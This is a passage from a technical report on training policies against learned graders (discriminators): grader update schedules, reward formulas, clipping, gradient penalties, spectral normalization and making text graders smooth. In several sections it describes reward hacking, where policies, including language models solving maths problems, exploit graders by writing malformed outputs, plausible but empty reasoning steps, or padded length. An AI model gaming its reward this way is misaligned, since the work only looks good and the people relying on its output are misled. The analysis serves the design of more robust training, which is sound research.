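An average can also hide a rare exploit. Suppose 10% of the policy's outputs use a trick that gets a D of 0.99, and the rest get 0.4. The average reward is 0.92, so the gate stays closed, even though outputs that use the trick get nine times the reward of the others. The gate opens only when more than about 12% of outputs use the trick.

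Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Their diversity score estimates the number of distinct chord patterns. They compared GAPT with a policy trained only by imitation, with their earlier system ReaLchords, and with a version of GAPT without the adversarial reward.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
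|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without adversarial reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, the adversarial reward recovered most of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed, without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity held over three training runs, in which diversity averaged 25.5 with the adversarial reward and 20.9 without it. Harmony rose by 0.020, barely more than the standard deviation between GAPT's own runs.

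Twelve experienced musicians also played live with three of the systems, without knowing which was which. They rated how well the chords matched their melody, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average on all three, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But the study didn't test GAPT without the adversarial reward, and ReaLchords had trained on one dataset instead of three and without GAPT's bonus for varied output, so we can't attribute GAPT's higher ratings to the grader alone.

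None of these comparisons tests the gate on its own. Removing the adversarial reward also removes the grader and the update ratio. The experiments in the appendix vary the reward weights, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the grader's input, but keep the same update schedule. Two further runs would test the gate. One would keep the ratio at one to five throughout, to find out whether the grader needs slowing down. The other would use a fixed ratio of about one to 30, which gives the same number of updates as the gate but at regular intervals.

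The appendix shows that the arrangement still depends on fixed rules. Without the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to write malformed chord sequences that earned high reward. The grader didn't prevent this, although such sequences should be easy to tell from real music. When the researchers restored only the penalty for malformed output, harmony returned to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1. Doubling the adversarial reward's weight in the full system lowered harmony to 0.456 and left diversity about the same.

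### Several grader updates for each policy update

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the opposite ratio, updating the grader three times for each policy update. They argue that a single update leaves the grader undertrained, which makes the reward noisy and easier to exploit. Their policies are language models that learn to reason from worked solutions to mathematical, medical and general exam questions. The grader trains alone for 250 steps before 400 steps of joint training, and its learning rate is twice the policy's.

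Two features of the method make a fast-learning grader less dangerous than it would be in the music system. One is how the researchers label the training data. The policy's own solutions count as good examples when their final answers match the expert's, so as the grader improves, it gets better at separating the policy's right answers from its wrong ones instead of rejecting everything the policy writes. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, labelling solutions by their answers instead of their source raised accuracy from 31% to 56%.

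The other is the form of the reward, which is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). This equals the grader's raw output. If one answer has a raw output of −7 and another −5, their rewards differ by 2, even though both have a D below 0.01. Under the music system's −log(1 − D), the rewards would differ by only 0.006. An overpowering grader therefore shrinks the reward differences that the music policy learns from, but not the differences in log-odds.

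Fanconi and colleagues' results show that training can succeed or fail at the same ratio, though they don't report a test of the ratio itself. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% accuracy on grade-school mathematics when the grader scored only the last token of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Plain imitation reached 70.1%. The researchers attribute the low score with every-token grading to mistakes on individual tokens, which become noise in the policy's reward.

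A small enough grader can be refitted from scratch instead of updated incrementally. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, so its objective has the single maximum that the convergence theorems require. Each fit can take up to 5,000 iterations. Half of the weight in the fit goes to the policy's outputs from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations, and the other half stays on the initial data. When the grader always reaches its optimum, the choice of data, rather than the learning rate, controls how fast the reward changes.

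### When the grader drifts towards approval

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) worry more about a lenient grader than an overpowering one. One language model solves mathematical problems, and a second, usually smaller, model gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether each slice of roughly 320 tokens is sound. The policy's reward is the share of slices judged sound plus a point for a correct final answer. The researchers warn that the grader may drift towards overly positive judgments, while the policy learns to write steps that look plausible but have little content.

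Changing how fast the grader learns wouldn't correct this drift, since a grader rewarded for approving will only become lenient sooner if it learns faster. Liu and colleagues update both models on every batch, at the same learning rate, and rely on the grader's reward to keep it strict. One part of that reward measures how well the grader's verdicts on the slices agree with whether the final answer is correct. The other part is the GAN objective, which rewards the grader for distinguishing the policy's slices from reference ones.

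Agreement with the outcome does less to prevent leniency as the policy improves. If the policy gets 90% of its answers right, a grader that approves every slice already agrees with the outcome 90% of the time. The GAN objective doesn't have this problem, because the training batch contains equal numbers of reference and generated slices. But it penalizes the grader for approving a slice the policy wrote, even when the slice is sound.

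Liu and colleagues tested both parts on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, with a seven-billion-parameter policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 56.3%, and adding a fixed version of the slice grader raised this to 58.6%. Training the grader on agreement alone gave 59.4%, on the GAN objective alone 60.2%, and on both 61.3%. This comparison tests whether the grader should learn at all, with the rest of its design held constant, but does not test update ratios between zero and one. The 2.7-point gain from training the grader is less than one problem out of 30, although the researchers averaged over 30 evaluations to reduce noise.

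### Limits on the reward

Engineers can also limit how much reward any one output can earn. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues separate the grader's estimate of how expert-like a behaviour is from the formula that turns it into a reward, and note that most research has gone into the estimate. Reward formulas differ most at extreme scores.

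| Reward | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | D = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.1 | 1 | 9.9 | 100 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Damani and colleagues compared these four formulas mathematically and chose D itself. In their method, an output that fails an automatic check earns zero, and one that passes earns the reward from the grader. This rules out the log-odds, because a correct answer with a D of 0.12 would earn −2, and the policy would do better by getting the answer wrong. Against an optimal grader, the log-odds of the policy's outputs average to minus the KL divergence between the policy and the human examples, so the average is never above zero. Until the policy matched the examples exactly, passing the check more often would therefore lower its reward.

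The other two formulas are always positive but have no upper limit. A few outputs with extreme scores can then dominate an update, which makes training noisy, and the policy has a strong incentive to look for such outputs. Going from a D of 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles −log(1 − D) but adds only about 0.01 to D. D's upper limit of 1 doesn't correct the grader's errors, however, because a bad output with a D of 0.99 still earns almost the maximum reward.

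Using D as the reward shrinks the differences between low scores. Raw outputs of −7 and −5 again give rewards only 0.006 apart, and the difference stays small because Damani and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It is therefore important that the grader not get too far ahead of the policy, so after training it alone for 20 steps, they update it only when its accuracy on the policy's latest batch falls below 80%.

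Their gate opens much earlier than the one in the music system, which opens only once the grader rates the policy's outputs as probably real. Accuracy is also a rough measure of how far ahead the grader is, because it depends only on whether each score falls on the correct side of ½. It is the same whether the policy's outputs get 0.4 or 0.001.

The gate didn't prevent oscillation when the grader had an easy shortcut. In a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues compared a grader that read whole stories with one that read summaries of plot, style and tone. The whole-story grader relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Using summaries made training steadier and increased the reward from a separate judge of story quality. The researchers used the same 80% threshold in all their experiments, so the difference came from the grader's input.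 They write that their engineering effort reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

Clipping is a simpler limit, which replaces any reward beyond a chosen bound with the bound itself. Fanconi and colleagues clip the log-odds of each token. In a separate test of this choice on a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 57% with bounds of ±1, 54% with ±3, 58% with ±5, 52% with ±10 and 58% with no clipping. The results follow no trend, and they call clipping a secondary choice. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that clipping substantially helped only one of the four reward formulas they tried. That formula contains an exponential and can produce very large values. The gains for −log(1 − D) were small.

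The sign of the reward can matter more than its size when the policy controls how long an episode lasts. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode whether or not it behaves like the expert. Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the others on tasks where an episode ended if the robot fell, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for episode length.

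### What has been tested

The closest thing to a test of the update ratio changes how much the policy learns from each batch, rather than how often the grader learns. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher, resumed a run at step 150 with four passes over each batch of the policy's experience. By step 300, the share of attempts that succeeded at some point had risen by 7.8 percentage points, to 76.6%. The original run has no evaluation at step 300, so part or all of the gain may come from the additional steps rather than the four passes.

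The table lists the pace each system used and any separate test of it. Rates are the grader's learning rate divided by the policy's.

| System | Rate | Grader updates | Gate | Was the pace tested by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 180 at peak | 1 per 5 policy updates for 200 updates, then about 1 per 30 | Average −log(1 − D) above 1.0 | No |
| Fanconi and colleagues | 2 | 3 per policy update | None | No, only clipping |
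| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 1 per policy update | None | Only against a fixed grader |
| Damani and colleagues | 1 | At most 1 per policy update | Accuracy below 80% | No |
| *TAD* | Not compared | Four policy passes per batch in one run | None reported | Yes, but without a matched baseline |

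## What do gradient penalties and spectral normalization do to a grader?

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization limit how sharply a grader's score changes between similar outputs. They restrict which functions the grader can learn, without changing the update schedule.

Steepness matters most for policies that make images, because they learn directly from the grader's gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to move the pixels in the direction that raises the score. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical pictures, the gradient is very large at the jump and close to zero elsewhere, so the policy gets either a huge update or almost none.

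A grader's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most its score can change per unit of distance between two outputs. For a smooth grader, K is the maximum length of its gradient.

### Penalties at sampled points

Researchers first wanted this limit for a theoretical reason. The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, replaces the discriminator's probability with an unrestricted score and trains the grader to maximize how far the average score of real data exceeds that of generated data. If the grader's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. Without the limit, the grader could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores.

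The original WGAN enforced the limit by clipping every weight to a narrow range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that clipping produces overly simple graders. In a 12-layer network, it also made gradients grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer at all three ranges they tried. Their alternative, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty to the grader's loss:

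λ · average of (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Here ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the score at x̂, and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is its length. Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real picture and a generated one. With λ = 10, the value in all the paper's experiments, a gradient of length 1.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 and a gradient of length 1 adds none.

The gradient penalty pushes the gradient's length toward 1 from both above and below, because the ideal WGAN grader has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere on the data and the generated pictures. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalizes only lengths above 1, and reports steadier training that depends less on the penalty's weight, λ.

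Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small images, once as ordinary GANs and once with WGAN-GP. They measured image quality with the inception score. If a score above 5 counts as success, 147 designs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both methods, and none only as an ordinary GAN. WGAN-GP also uses a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

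Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proposed two simpler penalties:

R1 = (γ/2) · average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real data  
R2 = (γ/2) · average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over the policy's outputs

Both push the gradient towards zero instead of one, and γ sets their weight.

All three penalties act only at the points they sample. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that WGAN-GP leaves large parts of the space unexamined. R1 covers even less, so a grader can be flat at every training picture and still be steep right beside one.

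### A limit on every layer

Spectral normalization limits the grader's slope at every input. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. The largest singular value of W, written σ(W), is the most that W can stretch any vector. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) replace W with W/σ(W), so the layer can't lengthen a difference between two inputs.

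Computing σ(W) exactly at every update would be slow, so they estimate it by power iteration. Starting from a random vector u, each pass computes

v = Wᵀu, rescaled to length 1  
u = Wv, rescaled to length 1  
σ(W) ≈ uᵀWv

Each pass turns u and v towards the directions of greatest stretch. If W stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 1, and u starts halfway between them, the first pass gives a norm estimate of 2.86 and the second gives 2.998. One pass per update is enough in practice, because the weights change little between updates and u carries over. A low estimate leaves the layer's norm slightly above 1. In the example, dividing by 2.86 leaves a norm of 1.05, and Miyato and colleagues measured norms between about 1 and 1.05 throughout training.

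The limits on the layers combine into a limit on the whole network. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so only the matrices can amplify, and

Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_L)

Three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 0.5 can amplify a difference at most threefold, because the bound is the product of the norms. If every norm is 1, the bound is also 1. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same bound and describes a softer alternative that penalizes large norms instead of fixing them at 1.

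The bound is usually loose, because a network reaches it only if each layer stretches most in the same direction as the next. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, both have a norm of 1, but together they shrink every difference to a tenth of its size. If ten layers each pass on 80% of a difference, only 11% of it reaches the score. ReLU shrinks differences further by turning all negative numbers into zero. *DREG* (2026) criticizes spectral normalization for ignoring the activation function's local slopes and constraining every layer equally.

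As a result, a grader with a nominal limit of 1 may be much flatter than the limit requires, and too flat for its task. *Reweighting Adversarial Networks for Unbinned Unfolding* (2026) uses adversarial training to correct physics measurements for detector distortions. It keeps the gradient penalty but drops spectral normalization, which was too restrictive and gave worse results.

The bound doesn't hold as stated for some layers. The usual calculation ignores a convolution's stride and padding, which affect its norm, so the limit can be off by a constant factor. Standard attention, the central operation of Transformer networks, is a more serious exception because, as *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) notes, it has no overall Lipschitz constant even when all its weight matrices have bounded norms.

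### How a penalty damps the swings

The *Dirac-GAN* of Mescheder and colleagues is simple enough to show exactly how a penalty affects training. All the real data are at 0, the policy always outputs a single number θ, and the grader scores an output x as ψx, so ψ is the slope of its score. A high score means that the output looks fake. The grader adjusts ψ to maximize f(ψθ) + f(0), and the policy adjusts θ to minimize it. For the original GAN, f(t) = −log(1 + e^−t), so f′(0) = ½.

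With equal learning rates and very small steps, the two numbers change at these rates:

θ: −f′(ψθ)ψ  
ψ: f′(ψθ)θ

Near the solution θ = ψ = 0, f′(ψθ) is close to f′(0), so the system behaves like the xy game at half speed. Its matrix has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0). The eigenvalues, ±i f′(0), have zero real part, so θ and ψ circle the solution. When θ reaches the data at 0, the grader's slope is steepest, so it pushes the policy past that point.

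Because the slope is ψ everywhere, R1 and R2 both equal γψ²/2. Subtracting this from the grader's objective adds −γψ to the rate of change of ψ. The second row of the matrix becomes (f′(0), −γ), so the eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + f′(0)² = 0, which gives

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

Both real parts are negative for any positive γ, so the pair converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps. With f′(0) = ½, the square root is zero at γ = 1. This is critical damping, where the pair converges as fast as it can without oscillating.

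| γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals inward, with each turn cutting the distance to about 28% |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Approaches without rotating |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | Approaches without rotating, but ten times more slowly |

The penalty gives the grader a best answer to a fixed policy, which it doesn't have in the xy game. For θ near 0, that answer is ψ = θ/(2γ). A heavier penalty makes this slope gentler and weakens the push towards the data, which is why training with γ = 5 is so slow. Unequal learning rates without a penalty didn't help, as in the xy game.

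WGAN-GP doesn't converge in this game if the learning rate and the number of grader updates per policy update are fixed. Its penalty pulls ψ towards 1 or −1, so the grader keeps pushing the policy even after the policy has reached the data. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice.

They also proved that R1 and R2 make neural GANs converge if training starts close enough to the solution. The proof allows for different sets of weights that produce the same function, which the theorems on unequal learning rates exclude. It assumes that the policy can match the data exactly, that the grader can detect any mismatch, and that at the solution the grader scores 0 everywhere in some neighbourhood of the data.

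The grader at the solution is therefore flat. In the Dirac-GAN it is flat everywhere, because ψ = 0 gives an output of 7 the same score as an output of 0, so it could not be used to train a new policy. In a neural GAN it has to be flat only around the data. In the paper's two-dimensional experiments, runs with R1 and R2 ended with graders that were flat around the data, while unpenalized and WGAN-GP runs did not. R1 and R2 thus gave the convergence they were designed for, but they did so by removing the differences in the grader's scores near good outputs.

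### Penalties outside their theories

If WGAN-GP's penalty works because it makes the grader measure the Wasserstein distance, it should do little for a GAN that doesn't use that distance. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* by adding the penalty to an ordinary GAN whose generator maximizes log D. They also tested a penalty that applies at points near the real data, taken from another GAN variant, DRAGAN.

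On artificial data lying along a line, both penalties made training steadier and brought the generator closer to the data, with results averaged over 1,000 runs per setting. On three image datasets, Fedus and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rates and input sizes, and the penalized GANs did well over a wider range of them. Neither penalty was clearly better, and combining them brought no further gain. Each penalized GAN still collapsed to a narrow range of pictures on one dataset.

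These results are evidence against the Wasserstein explanation and suggest that the penalties mainly improve how training proceeds. Varying the number of grader updates provides more direct evidence. The unpenalized GAN did worse with 100 grader updates per policy update than with one, five or ten. The penalized GAN worked better with frequent grader updates than the unpenalized one did, although more updates didn't always improve it.

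Miyato and colleagues similarly found that spectral normalization tolerates higher learning rates than WGAN-GP, which uses a gradient penalty. At a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the usual WGAN-GP setting, WGAN-GP failed to train good generators on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, while spectral normalization still worked. With each method at its best settings on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization reached an FID of 29.3 and WGAN-GP reached 40.2 (lower is better). A method that pushes all singular values to 1, instead of capping the largest, reached 29.0.

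The broadest comparison comes from adversarial imitation learning, where the policy receives the grader's scores but not its gradient. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularizers, methods that restrain what a grader learns, across ten simulated robot tasks. Spectral normalization performed best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, on par with weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout and weight decay are standard elsewhere in machine learning, but Orsini and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either in this setting.

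On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little or no difference. This contradicted an earlier study, which had called gradient penalties necessary after testing them with only one set of training settings. Regularization mattered more on harder tasks, such as making a humanoid robot walk or a robotic hand use a hammer.

### What a modern GAN still needs

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tried to remove as many stabilizing tricks as possible. Their model, R3GAN, keeps both R1 and R2 and uses a *relativistic* loss, which depends on the difference between the scores of a generated picture and a real one. They proved that training with this loss and either penalty alone converges if it starts near the solution, but in practice they needed both penalties.

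The demonstration used StackedMNIST, a dataset of stacked handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations. Each row gives the number of combinations the generator produced and how far their frequencies were from equal.

| Loss and penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Diverged | – |
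| Ordinary, R1 only | Diverged | – |

Training with R1 alone still failed when the penalty's weight was varied from 0.1 to 100. In each failed run, the grader's gradient on generated pictures exploded. The convergence proof assumes that training starts near the solution, where generated and real pictures coincide and R1 limits the gradient on both. Early in training they are far apart, so R1 doesn't stop the grader from becoming very steep on generated pictures, where the policy gets its signal. R2 addresses this by penalizing the gradient on those pictures.

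Stable training did not by itself produce good images. On a dataset of faces, Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2 down to a bare network, which worsened its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered this only to 11.65. A more modern network design then brought it to 7.05, and the researchers credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the design. They also report that training often fails without a convergent loss, with a higher learning rate or momentum, or with normalization layers such as batch normalization. R3GAN therefore still relies partly on a low learning rate and momentum, and the researchers had not tested it on large text-to-image tasks.

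Work from 2026 still uses these penalties but adapts them to new graders. *AgentGarten* (2026) computes R1 and R2 exactly for a grader that adds a small trainable network to a large frozen one. Li and colleagues adapt R1 to graders that score each region of a picture separately. The usual shortcut applies R1 to the average score. If two scores have slopes of 10 and −10, their average has a slope of 0, so R1 adds no penalty even though both scores are steep. Their version sums the squared slopes of the separate scores, which gives 200 in this example.

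A gradient penalty may also need a limit on scale. In *EmbeddGAN* (2026), the grader turns pictures into vectors and compares the distances between them, which it can inflate by making the vectors longer. *EmbeddGAN* tested R1 and a rule that fixes every vector's length, separately and together. The FID was 70.2 with neither, 54.3 with R1 alone, 179.2 with fixed lengths alone and 29.3 with both. Each setting had only one training run, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact differences.

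*ROAD* provides the clearest recent example of a grader that needs such limits. It trains a one-step text-to-image model against a grader that processes images through a frozen encoder. A plain Transformer grader collapsed, but a similar one trained successfully after Li and colleagues added three controls: spectral normalization, a cap on the sensitivity of attention, and small starting weights for each block's contribution. With this grader, the model reached an FID of 14.5, compared with 19.0 with a smaller convolutional grader. They added all three controls at once, so it's unclear which of them prevented the collapse.

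### Better judgments or smaller swings?

These limits may produce the gains by making the grader's judgments more accurate, or only by restricting how much the policy's reward can change.

Gulrajani and colleagues provide direct evidence that a gradient penalty leads to better judgments from a grader than weight clipping does. They held the generated data fixed and trained graders until they stopped improving. The graders with clipped weights learned only a crude outline of the difference between real and generated data, while those with a gradient penalty captured its finer structure. Because the policy didn't change, a steadier reward can't explain the result. Miyato and colleagues similarly found that clipping left the grader's layers dependent on a few features, while spectral normalization let them use many. Neither comparison shows that these methods are better than leaving the grader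 unconstrained.

Orsini and colleagues offer some support that doesn't depend on clipping. They found that regularizers helped more with human demonstrations than with those from a trained agent, and they suggest that graders overfit more easily to human quirks. A grader that memorizes fewer quirks should judge new behaviour better.

More accurate judgments don't necessarily produce a better policy, though. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, found that standard methods fail to enforce the Lipschitz limit. Their method enforced it and estimated the ideal grader accurately, but they describe the resulting pictures as competitive, not clearly better. If accuracy were the main source of the gains, the pictures should have improved more.

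Limiting a grader's Lipschitz constant limits how much its updates can change the difference in reward between two outputs. If the outputs are 0.1 apart and the constant never exceeds 1, their scores can't differ by more than 0.1. Even if the grader reverses its ranking of the two, the difference in reward changes by at most 0.2, however many updates it makes. An unrestricted grader has no such limit. This would explain why the penalized GAN of Fedus and colleagues tolerated 100 grader updates better.

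Spectral normalization also slows the grader's learning. Multiplying W by any positive number leaves W/σ(W) unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to W, and each plain gradient step makes W larger, which tends to increase σ(W). The gradient contains a factor of 1/σ(W), and the normalization divides the step by σ(W) again, so an update at σ(W) = 5 changes the normalized matrix only 1/25 as much as at σ(W) = 1. Adam largely cancels the first factor but not the second. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which spectral normalization shrinks gradients as the weights grow.

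If regularizers help by slowing the grader's learning, a low learning rate should be able to replace them, and Orsini and colleagues found that it partly could. The very low rates mentioned in the previous section greatly helped graders with no regularizer, but mattered much less for graders with spectral normalization, a gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay. The researchers suspect a very low rate can itself act as a regularizer. The result doesn't fully separate the effect of slower learning from that of reduced memorization, because a slow grader also has less opportunity to memorize its examples.

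Smaller swings in the grader explain more of the evidence on stability than better judgments do. They fit the findings that penalties damp oscillation in the Dirac-GAN, that training with them tolerates a grader that updates quickly, and that a low learning rate can partly replace them. Better judgments explain why penalties work better than weight clipping, and probably some of the gain when examples are few.

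A limit on steepness can also make judgments worse. Two pictures of the sum 5 + 8 + 28, one with the answer 41 and one with 31, differ in only a few pixels, so a very smooth grader has to give them similar scores. For text, the right measure of distance isn't obvious. The limit also doesn't rule out blind spots, since a grader that gives every output the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero. None of these experiments looked for blind spots by training a new policy against the finished grader.

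Li and colleagues found signs of a blind spot in a grader with strong limits on its slope. Their grader receives the encoder's features only after a random mixing, which normally stays fixed throughout training. With a fixed mixing, picture quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined, while the grader kept scoring real pictures about 5 points above generated ones. When the researchers replaced the mixing with a new random one, the gap fell to about zero. This drop alone is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the grader had never trained on features mixed in the new way.

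Their second test avoids this problem. They trained new, simple classifiers to separate real from generated pictures, using either the original mixing or a fresh one. The classifiers did worse with the original, so the policy's remaining faults were harder to detect in the features its grader used than in freshly mixed ones. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline.

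## Can a grader of text be made smooth?

Engineers can make a grader of text smooth, but only with respect to a chosen distance between texts. The distances that are easy to compute are poor indicators of whether an answer is right, so smoothness under one of them can make the grader worse at judging answers.

Slightly changing the numbers that make up an image gives another image. Text consists of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, and nothing lies between one token and another. A neural grader replaces each token with an embedding, a learned list of numbers. WGAN-GP applies its penalty at points between real and generated examples, but the point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "seven" isn't the embedding of any token, so a penalty there restrains the grader on inputs it will never receive. R1 avoids this problem by measuring the gradient at real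 texts, but a grader can be flat right around the embedding of "42" and still score "43" very differently.

The varying length of texts is another obstacle. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that the methods for images assume inputs of a fixed size.

### Three distances

Suppose the right answer to a question is 42. A correct grader gives "The answer is 42" a score of 1 and "The answer is 43" a score of 0. It also gives 1 to "Multiplying six by seven gives forty-two, which solves this problem."

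Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counted in words, the wrong answer is one edit from the right one, while the paraphrase is ten edits away because it has ten words and shares none with the original.

If the grader's Lipschitz constant is 0.1 per edit, its scores for 42 and 43 can differ by at most 0.1, so it cannot score both correctly. But its scores for the original and the paraphrase can differ by 1, the whole range. Raising the constant to 1 removes the limit, since any two different texts are at least one edit apart and no two scores differ by more than 1.

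GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a gap of 0.1 between correct and incorrect answers is enough if the answers differ only in the number. But real answers also differ in wording, which could change the score ten times as much as correctness does.

Distance between embeddings has a similar fault. Models tend to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, and these words include numbers and many opposites, such as "good" and "bad".

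Distance in meaning would be large between 42 and 43 and zero for the paraphrase. It is hard to measure, because a measure that recognizes 43 as a serious change already makes many of the grader's judgments. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a Lipschitz penalty to a reward model that reads images, and has the same problem. It uses straight-line distance between states and calls how to measure distance accurately an open problem.

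Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the harm done by a poor choice of distance between texts. Their models classified whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers attacked these models by swapping words for synonyms, which shouldn't change the correct answer, and by swapping one word for its antonym, which usually should. An attack succeeds when the model answers the altered example incorrectly. They then trained a BERT model on sentences with random words replaced by close neighbours in embedding space.

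| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms pulled together, antonyms pushed apart | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on synonyms alone made the model ignore more of the changes that matter. The remedy in the last row also trains the model to move a sentence's internal representation away from that of its antonym version. This improved both results over ordinary training, but it required outside knowledge about which changes matter, in the form of a dictionary of antonyms.

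### Limits over edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues worked out how to calculate a Lipschitz constant over character edits for a small convolutional network. As in spectral normalization, they bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. They can then certify that a limited number of edits won't change the network's verdict. For example, if the winning class leads by 3.5 and the constant is 1, three edits can't change the verdict.

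They tested the method by having the network classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Always choosing the more common label would be right 55.7% of the time.

| Training | Bound on the constant | Accuracy | Accuracy certified under edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,850 | 89.0% | 0% |
| Constant fixed at 1 | 1 | 62.8% | 7.3% |
| Heavy penalty on the constant | About 0 | 56.2% | 55.7% |

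The heavily penalized network has by far the most certificates because it almost ignores the text. These networks each had only one convolutional layer, so a larger network might lose less accuracy. But the method doesn't cover transformers, the usual design for language models, partly because they group characters into tokens.

*Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier, including a transformer. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. *SAFER* (2020) alters the copies by swapping words for similar ones, and *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and fills the gaps with similar ones. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers four kinds of word-level change.

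Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that certificates for substitutions no longer hold once someone inserts a word. Their method randomly deletes each word with a probability between 80% and 95%, and its certificates cover insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Suppose a grader averages its scores over copies of a text in which each word is deleted with probability 90%. Two texts that differ in one word produce identical copies whenever that word is deleted, so their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ by at most 0.1. This is the same limit per edit as in the example above, and again the grader can't separate 42 from 43, because nine copies in ten don't contain the number.

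The certificates also cover few edits. At 90% deletion, the formula in *CERT-ED* certifies at most six word edits, even when every copy gets the same verdict. Across five datasets, with texts averaging from 38 to 385 words, the median certificate covered two to eight edits. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The largest drop was on film reviews, where the researchers suggest a single word such as "not" can decide the verdict.

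Each prediction used 1,000 copies. At that rate, scoring 256 answers per policy update would take 256,000 grader evaluations.

### Limits inside a transformer

It is hard to limit how fast a transformer grader's score changes with its input embeddings, because transformers use attention. In attention, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. The weights depend on products of the tokens' vectors, so vectors of large magnitude make the weights very sensitive to small changes. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no single constant bounds this sensitivity for all inputs.

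The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. That token gives every token the same weight, so its output is a plain average. If its vector moves slightly away from zero, the weights shift towards tokens on the same side, at a rate that grows with the variance of the vectors.

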